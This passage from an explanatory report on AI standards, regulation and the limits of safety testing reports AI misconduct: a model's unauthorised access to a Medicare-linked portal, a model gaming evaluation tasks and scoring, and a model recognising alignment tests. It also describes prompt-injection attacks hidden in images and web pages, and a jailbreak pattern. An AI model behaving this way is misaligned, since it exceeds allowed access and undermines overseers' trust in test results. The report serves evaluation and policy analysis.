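The second project, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, has a wider aim. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies hoped to launch the organisation by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, The Information, 2026). As of early December, it did not appear to have started work.

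*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the planned authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA. Hassabis also expected most of the money to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs highly paid specialists and a great deal of computing power.

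The comparison with FINRA omits the legal backing that makes FINRA effective. US law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI companies had first wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. They now plan to go ahead without that oversight and have not said what powers the new body would have. A company it expelled could apparently keep selling its model.

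### Comparing the routes

| Route | Speed | Expertise | Openness | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | About three years | Experts from national bodies, many of them company employees | Any country can join, but most drafts are closed | Countries vote |
| JTC 21 | More than three years for EN 18286 | Similar, with Commission observers | The public can comment on a full draft, but earlier ones are confidential | National bodies vote, and the Commission can refuse to cite |
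| Appia | Can publish without national ballots | Companies that build models and cloud services | Promises open specifications | Backers include companies whose products assessors would check |
| Planned Authority | Launch planned by early 2027 | Staff with access to the most advanced models | Membership and voting rules not yet public | No government oversight planned |

The main arguments for industry-led standards are speed and knowledge. Developers know how their newest models fail months before anyone outside does, and they can try a test on those models before writing it into a standard. A volunteer in JTC 21 may never have had internal access to such a model. A few companies can also revise a document in weeks, while an ISO committee needs a vote from dozens of countries. If the alternative is no standard for general-purpose models before 2030, an imperfect one from the companies could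 prevent some harm in the meantime.

Companies that write the standards for their own models could choose tests that those models already pass, or requirements so expensive that only large firms can meet them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Both Gomez and the companies he criticises have a commercial interest in this argument.

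Industry also influences public committees. Pouget and colleagues report complaints that well-funded technology companies dominate the European process, which happens largely in private. The European consumer organisation ANEC did contribute to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the German edition costs at least €149.80, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required the Commission to release four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety, but most standards still cost money.

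On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her office can investigate the Commission and embarrass it. An industry body outside government would have no such watchdog unless its founders created one.

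The more important difference is who can reject a draft. Company employees may write much of an ISO draft, but they need the votes of countries that don't build frontier models, and in Europe they also need the Commission's approval. Nobody outside the industry is yet known to have that power in the planned Authority. The Authority's membership also affects its standing in trade law, because the WTO agreement defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. A body limited to three American companies would probably not qualify, so no government would have to base regulations on its standards.

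Companies are therefore best placed to write test methods, which outsiders can repeat and criticise. If company A publishes a way to measure how much its model helps a novice build a weapon, a government laboratory can run the same test and report that it misses something. A pass mark is harder to correct this way, because it depends on how much risk someone is willing to impose on others. Appia could send its methods to SC 42 for a vote. The Authority would need a public body that could reject its pass marks, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can reject FINRA's rules.

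## What makes a company follow a standard?

ISO, CEN and the Appia Foundation can't fine companies that ignore their standards. Companies follow a standard when ignoring it would hurt them more than following it. The possible consequences, roughly from weakest to strongest, are bad publicity, a lost contract, a higher insurance premium, a court judgment, a fine and the loss of a whole market. This order has exceptions. For example, a hospital chain that buys half of company B's output has more influence over B than a regulator that rarely opens a case.

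### What became of earlier pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models' parameters from theft and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores each company on evidence it had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

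The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

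Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.) But a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason to keep security measures secret. High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models got the points automatically.

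The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anything, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without it. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the promises.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most had not fully kept the promise. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

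*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better, even though companies with decades less experience than an airline could be expected to score badly. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework but published none.

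The companies lost points for vague language. A developer that says it "may consider" pausing a dangerous project can't break that promise. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several judge their own risk against their competitors', so they could all lower their standards together without any of them violating its own framework.

Stelling and colleagues scored the companies on what they wrote, but a company's conduct can be worse than its written commitments. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which ranked third in the scoring.

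The newest pledges are no more precise. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

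On 4 December King Charles III hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting he had called in Scotland in September. The principles' themes include human accountability and "prudence at the frontier", but they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). It is unclear who has agreed to them. LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but the Foundation mentions only "participants" from these companies.

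Pledges can serve as drafts of later laws. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and California now requires them. Breaking a pledge can also be illegal, because the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public promise as deception. It put Facebook under a binding order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. But the commission would struggle to build such a case on noncommittal wording such as "may consider".

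### Customers and insurers

A hospital in Lisbon can make a voluntary standard binding on its supplier, company B, by writing it into their contract. The contract could require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, error rates for each language, and notice before B switches to a new version of company A's model. If B fails to deliver, the hospital can withhold payment. This doesn't require a new law, but the contract binds only B, and A is unlikely to change how it trains its models for one hospital.

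Governments have more bargaining power because they buy so much. American federal agencies generally use only cloud services that have passed a security assessment called FedRAMP, so the largest cloud companies go through it. The European Commission has published model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, so small towns don't have to draft their own.

Purchasing rules fail when staff get the product outside the purchasing process. In April 2025 NHS England, which ran England's public health service, published requirements for AI tools that record and summarise consultations. By June it was warning that clinicians widely used tools that did not meet the requirements.

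An insurer can charge a company less if good evidence shows that a claim is less likely. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of facing a €10 million claim. The insurer has to charge at least €100,000 a year to break even. If an independent test convinces the insurer that the chance is only 0.5%, the premium can fall by €50,000, so the company gains from any test that costs less than that. Insurers have encouraged testing before, as when American fire insurers helped to fund Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in 1894.

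AI is harder to insure than electrical wiring because insurers have few past claims to estimate the risk from. If 200 firms build on A's model, one fault could also lead to 200 claims in the same week, and an insurer that covered all 200 firms might not survive. Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. But a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1.

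### Liability along the chain

B will buy insurance only if it fears claims, so the pressure from insurers depends on liability law. WHO wants liability to cover every company in the chain, so that an injured patient gets compensation even when the companies blame each other. One way is to let a court make any responsible company pay in full and leave the companies to divide the bill. A then has a reason to ask how B uses the model, and B has a reason to demand A's test results.

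The EU's new product liability directive comes close to this. It covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Makers of defective components are also liable, which could include A.

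Voluntary standards also matter in court. The patient's lawyer can ask why B skipped a test that its competitors perform, and B can cite its compliance with a standard as evidence that the product was safe. Neither argument settles the case, but because of both, B has a reason to know what the standard requires.

Critics object that liability also deters useful products. Suppose B's tool prevents 100 serious errors and causes one. The person it harmed may sue B for damages, but B earns little extra from the errors it prevented because the people it helped will probably never know. B may therefore withdraw a tool that makes patients safer overall.

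In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market, prices rose sharply and supplies ran short. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund could keep lawsuits from driving medical AI off the market. But a flat tax charges careful and careless companies the same rate, so regulators would have to replace the pressure that lawsuits had put on companies to be careful.

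The objection is weaker when a company can't show that its product helps anyone. In November 2025 Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18 after several families sued over harm to their children. The lawsuits probably contributed, though politicians and regulators were also pressing the company. Losing such a product might matter less than losing a vaccine, but some teenagers may have found the chats helpful, and nobody has good evidence on how many.

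### How a standard gains force under EU law

Lawsuits usually come after someone has suffered harm. A law can require safeguards beforehand and use a standard to fill in the details.

Suppose the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply to B's intake assistant. Article 17 requires B to have a quality management system. B follows EN 18286, keeps records of how it did so, signs a declaration that the product complies with the Act, and adds the CE mark. Because of the presumption of conformity, an inspector who considers the quality management system inadequate has to show where it falls short of the Act. If B had designed its own, B would have to show that it was good enough.

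The presumption applies only to the requirements that a standard covers, so complying with EN 18286 is no defence if the assistant misses too many heart attacks. If the standard itself turns out to be inadequate, a member state can ask the Commission to withdraw the citation, which would end the presumption.

B has some time to prepare, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

| Date | What takes effect |
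|---|---|
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and emergency triage (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

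The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a March draft of the postponement, cited late standards as one reason for it, along with delays in setting up national supervision and conformity assessment. Even with a complete set of standards, B might have had trouble finding a body able to assess its product.

Once the rules apply, the maximum fine for breaking the main high-risk requirements is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, so if B has a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine is €300,000. The maximum rises to €35 million or 7% for practices that the Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

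### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Signing the Code of Practice has advantages for a company, though it doesn't give the company's general-purpose model the presumption of conformity. The Commission focuses on whether a signatory keeps to the Code, and must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other adequate way that it complies. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

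Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from A, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require A to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have A withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine is again 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how often it will use them.

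A fine deters a company only if it is large enough and likely enough. Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion, so its maximum fine is €600 million (3% of that), and it could earn an extra €50 million by skipping a month of safety tests. If money were its only concern, it would run the tests if the chance of the maximum fine was above one in twelve (50/600). The European Commission therefore needs enough skilled staff to catch violations, as well as the legal power to punish them.

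### California, China and Australia

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A developer would save far more than that by skipping its tests, so a single fine wouldn't deter it even if punishment were certain, though bad publicity or fines for many separate violations might.

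Each company also writes the framework it has to follow. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a company can make a violation harder to prove by committing to very little. Promises like those made at Seoul are still imprecise, even though SB 53 has made them enforceable.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, came out in November 2026, about a year after the law passed. It is a guide to putting the law into practice and doesn't measure how many companies obey it, but its recommendations suggest where the state's checks are weak. According to the report, California needs stronger outside evaluation, a way to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. It also needs a way to sort incident reports by urgency so that dangerous cases don't get lost among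 minor ones.

China uses numerical pass marks. Companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which has since become a national standard, explains how to test the model. A tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.

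Europe has no performance standard like this one for general-purpose models. Companies have a strong reason to meet it because they can't legally launch without filing. But the value of a pass depends on what the questions test. The document's list of risks includes discrimination and inaccurate medical information, but it begins with violations of "core socialist values", so a model can lose marks for answering a political question accurately.

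Australia is planning binding rules after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Xinhua reported in *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) that a government review made 18 recommendations, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 10 November the government had accepted them all. He also announced a new regulator and binding duties for frontier AI companies.

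*AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) lists six duties that Australia would place on AI companies. They would have to secure their models during development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report significant incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks, and update their practices as standards evolve. These duties would be law, although the government calls its wider programme the Australian Standards for AI, a name introduced in July in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*.

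Australia has no bill yet. Mills expects one in early 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date. The government also hasn't decided how large the penalties will be. It has suggested a new criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm, and it plans a "digital duty of care" that would require them to build in safety from the start, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

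| Jurisdiction | Main duty | Status | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (general-purpose models) | Manage systemic risks and give the Commission evidence | Enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, and withdrawal from the market |
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| China | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | In force since August 2023 | Suspension of the service |
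| Australia | Six safety and security duties, including independent evaluation | Announced in November 2026 | Not yet decided |

### When rules spread and when companies stay away

A regulator that can close a market has the strongest threat against a company that wants to operate there. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. When the authority questioned the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block, which protected some Italians but did little to change the product.

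Strict rules in a large market can also affect people elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, calls this the "Brussels effect" in her 2020 book of that name. A company that wants to sell in the EU can make a separate European version or sell one version everywhere that meets EU rules, and it usually picks the cheaper option. If the EU required A to remove dangerous biology from its training data, A would have to train a second model to offer an unfiltered one elsewhere, so it would probably sell the filtered model worldwide. If the EU required only an on-screen warning, A could easily show it only in Europe.

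Legislators copy each other's rules too. California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi et al. A developer that has prepared the documents for California can reuse most of them in the other states, so it has less reason to oppose their frameworks.

Sometimes a company withholds its product from a market rather than comply with the rules there. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it published the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2 that September, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU, although they could still use the text-only versions. The dispute was mainly about data protection law and whether Meta could train on Europeans' posts, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of the AI Act.

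A company will stay out of a market if it expects to earn less there than it would spend on compliance and possible penalties. Even a mild rule can keep it out if the rule is unclear, because the company has to allow for the harshest interpretation. A precise standard reduces that uncertainty, so it can make a strict law easier to accept.

Australia has about 27 million people, compared with the EU's 450 million, so a developer could more easily do without Australian customers than European ones. But most of the six planned duties resemble those already in the EU's Code or California law, so a company that complies there would have little extra work. Independent evaluation could be an expensive exception if Australia required its own tests instead of accepting results from abroad.

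## How much can testing prove about a model?

Regulators, courts and customers can enforce a standard only if someone can show whether a model meets it. For requirements about a model's behaviour, most of the evidence comes from tests. Testers can prove that a failure is possible by producing one, but proving that failures are rare is much harder, even when a test finds none.

### What zero failures prove

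Suppose a tester checks n of company B's discharge letters and finds no wrong dose. Assume that every letter has the same unknown chance p of containing one, and that one letter's result has no bearing on the next. The chance that all n letters are correct is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the largest p that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

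When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a tester finds no failures in n trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out a rate of one wrong dose in 10,000 letters, the tester needs about 3/0.0001 = 30,000 letters with no wrong doses. If one letter contains a wrong dose, the tester needs about 47,000 letters in total. A tool that passes may still cause harm. If hospitals use it for 5 million letters a year, a rate just under one in 10,000 means almost 500 wrong doses.

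For very rare failures, the number of test runs needed soon becomes impractical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. It also suggests reducing that number by proving mathematically that most cases can't fail and testing only the rest. For example, B could have ordinary software copy the dose from any prescription in a standard format. If engineers can prove that this software never changes a dose, and it handles 99% of letters, then B only needs to handle 300 letters from the other 1% without an error to support the same overall limit of one in 10,000.

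Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this kind of arithmetic to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a test with no failures rules out a failure rate above about 0.6%. But if a regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. Kaur audited eight sets of tests and concluded that they were large enough to test for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

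### Why real tests prove less

The rule of three assumes that the tester draws cases at random from those the model will meet in use. Company B can do this with discharge letters because hospitals keep them. Company A can't do this before releasing a new chatbot because nobody has used it yet, so its staff have to guess what people will ask. If 2% of users write in a way that the test left out, such as a mixture of two languages, the model could fail all of those users and still get a perfect score.

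Attackers don't choose their prompts at random, and they can keep trying. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, they need about 30,000 varied attempts for a 95% chance of success, which is also the number of trials without a failure that would satisfy a regulator. Attackers can also learn from each attempt. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how experts at Britain's AISI found a single attack pattern that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

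A skilled attack that fails can be much stronger evidence of safety than safe answers to a long list of fixed prompts. In an example from Kaur, an attack works against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed attempt divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. But if the attack also worked against 85% of safe models, one failed attempt would reduce the odds by only a third. The attack's success rates are invented, and a tester could estimate real ones only by trying the attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

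Prompts also resemble each other. A tester may produce 30,000 of them by writing 300 questions and having software rephrase each one 100 times. If a model always treats the 100 versions alike, the tester really has 300 trials, and a clean result rules out only a failure rate above 1%. In less extreme cases, a standard formula gives the approximate number of independent trials:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

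Here m is the number of versions of each question, and r is the correlation between their results. If m is 100 and r is only 0.1, the 30,000 prompts provide about as much information as 2,750 independent ones, and the limit rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 900.

Test results also depend on how accurately the answers are graded. A dose is easy to check against a prescription, but most chatbot answers have no answer key, so testers often use a second AI model as the grader. If the grader misses half the failures, testers who record no failures in 30,000 answers can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about one in 5,000, rather than one in 10,000.

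AI graders sometimes accept harmful answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI grader with human annotators in ten languages. They disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in six languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the grader accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what the test required and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader approved, but the human annotator thought the answer encouraged the user to go ahead. The annotators were not fully consistent either, and sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

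### Scores that mislead

When regulators test a model for a dangerous ability, a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability. This process, called elicitation, involves choosing good instructions, suitable tools and a large enough computing budget, usually counted in tokens. When AISI raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI. Performance was still improving at the highest budget, so the result was only a lower limit on what the model could do.

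Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

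A model may already have seen a test's questions, because developers train on text from the internet and many benchmarks are public. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked for this with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They wrote more than 1,000 new problems of similar style and difficulty, and found that some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new set. The most capable models' accuracy hardly fell, so leaked questions did not explain their high scores. Testers can repeat this check with any public benchmark, but good new questions are expensive to write and can also leak into training data once published.

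Even without leaks, a benchmark stops being useful when most models do well on it. OpenAI's best system solved little more than half of the GSM8K problems when the company published them in 2021. By November 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was scoring about 95% to 96% in government tests, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). At that level, the remaining errors may reflect faulty questions or scoring as much as differences between models. A standard that names a benchmark therefore needs a rule for replacing it.

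The most serious problem for safety tests is that a model may recognise them. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so it did not seem to be hiding its abilities. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in a control version. The good result might therefore not hold when the model thinks it is not being tested.

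Adding more prompts doesn't solve the problem that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Even 30,000 clean answers may all have that cause. Testers also can't rely on the model's output to reveal this, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

### Images, sound and text together

A multimodal model gives attackers more places to hide an instruction. B's intake assistant for emergency departments accepts photographs, so a patient who wants to skip the queue could send a picture of a rash with faint text telling the assistant to rate the case as urgent. A nurse glancing at the picture might not notice the text. A test that used only typed requests would not detect this kind of attack.

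In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models in oncology* (2025), Jan Clusmann and colleagues showed that such attacks can work with medical images. They made 594 attacks on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all four were vulnerable. Some of the injected instructions were in the images themselves and hard for a person to see. These models are now old, and newer ones may resist the same attacks, but a tester has to try the attacks to find out.

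The software around the model can create a weakness too. Many products shrink large images before the model receives them. In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits made images whose hidden instructions became readable only after shrinking, and used them against several Google products. A laboratory that sent full-size images straight to the model would have missed this weakness. B's tester therefore needs to use the finished product, and should run each case with and without the hidden instruction to see whether it changes the answer.

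Accepting several types of input also increases the number of tests needed. Patients can use text, speech, photographs or any mixture of them, which makes seven kinds of input. To support a limit of one failure in 1,000 for each kind, B needs 3,000 cases without a failure for each, or 21,000 in total. B can't safely infer the results for mixed inputs from the results for single ones, because the assistant may handle a photograph and a description well separately but make mistakes when they conflict.

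### Three joint tests by government institutes

If two laboratories test the same model, they should get similar results. Government AI institutes have examined this in three published exercises through a network they set up in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Who ran the models |
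|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024: maths, reading and general knowledge | Llama 3.1 405B | Fourteen in the general-knowledge test | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore |
| February 2025: safeguards against harmful requests | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Ten, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan |
| July 2025: AI agents | Two anonymised models in each of two parts | Nine, in the part on fraud and data leaks | Mainly Singapore for fraud and leaks; the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU for cybersecurity |

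The first exercise produced the clearest evidence about reproducibility. All three institutes tested Llama on the same maths benchmark, GSM8K, using the same general method, but their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points. They compared their code and records and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long an answer could be. After corrections, Singapore AISI's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the American institute and 94.8% for the British one. If a standard had set a pass mark of 95%, the same model would have passed in Singapore and the United States but narrowly failed in Britain.

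In the reading test, the institutes deliberately used different instructions. The American team spent more time improving its instructions and had the model reason step by step. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the United Kingdom's. All three scores are correct, but the American one is closer to the best the model can do, while the British one may be closer to what a casual user gets. A standard therefore has to specify which of the two a test should measure.

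In the second exercise, human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and they were weakest against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around safeguards. On privacy, they did worse in English than in other languages, which surprised the testers. Vij and colleagues based the results on a single run per language, because a few repeated runs in English and Japanese had given consistent results. They recommended multiple runs in future.

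The third exercise tested agents, which use tools to carry out tasks and are harder to assess. Each model had only 156 tasks per language in the part on fraud and data leaks, so a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that agents failed about 30% of the harmless English tasks. Such failures make safety hard to judge, because an agent that tries to commit fraud may do no harm only because it can't work the payment tool, and a more capable version could succeed. The testers also hid malicious instructions in web pages and social media profiles, but agents sometimes copied them as ordinary text, so a more realistic attack might have succeeded more often.

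UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that its two AI graders disagreed with humans in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. In the cybersecurity part, agents ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look less capable than they were. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million led to almost no extra successes. AISI later found large gains from a higher limit in its own cyber test, so a standard can't set one limit and keep it for every model and task.

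These exercises tested agreement between laboratories less than the word "joint" suggests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each institute's role and found that the lead institutes always ran the models, while many of the others translated prompts, marked answers or analysed results. A fault in Singapore's software would have affected the answers that all the annotators in other countries received. They found no published exercise after July 2025, so there is little public evidence on whether government laboratories would agree about the models of late 2026.

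The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in late 2025. The United Kingdom now coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. In July 2026 the network completed its latest published work, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. The guide recommends using separate questions for improving the test setup and for the final score, because a tester who adjusts the instructions until the model does well on a set of questions can't use that set as fair evidence. It also recommends checking AI graders against human judgements and recording which company served the model, because the same model can perform differently on different providers' systems.

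The guide covers only automated tests that use existing benchmarks. It leaves out the evaluations regulators probably need most: attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. AISI expects the network's next guidance to focus particularly on agents.

### What an outside evaluator should disclose

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, lists six things that a report on a frontier model should contain, as far as security and confidentiality allow. The examples below are invented and describe a test of whether company A's model can carry out a cyberattack.

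| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | The test estimates the most the model can do and does not compare it with other models |
| The content | Forty simulated company networks, and the skills needed to break into each |
| The system tested | Model version, reasoning setting, tools, surrounding software and active safeguards |
| The budget | 100 million tokens and five attempts per network, with the average cost of a success |
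| The elicitation methods | Software that let the model keep notes and retry failed steps, and why a capable attacker would have something similar |
| The validity checks | How reviewers looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and signs that the model recognised the test, and how these affected the score |

Even a low success rate can be worrying if attackers can afford repeated attempts. If an attack works once in 100 attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker can expect to pay about $5,000 per success, which a criminal group could easily afford.

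These rules would make misleading reports easier to spot. A reader who saw a budget of 10 million tokens could ask what happened at 100 million. But the list doesn't include margins of error, which NAAIMES recommends reporting. It also doesn't settle how outsiders should test whether a model tends to act against its developer's intentions.

OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models. It asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline test of a model's abilities through Codex, its own coding product. This is reasonable because many users will work that way, but evaluators also need to be free to choose other setups. Besides good reporting habits, they need access to material such as the model's reasoning. Apollo could find signs of suspicion in GPT-5.5's reasoning only because OpenAI let it read that reasoning. A standard could require developers to give testers such access.

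### What a test-method standard could fix now

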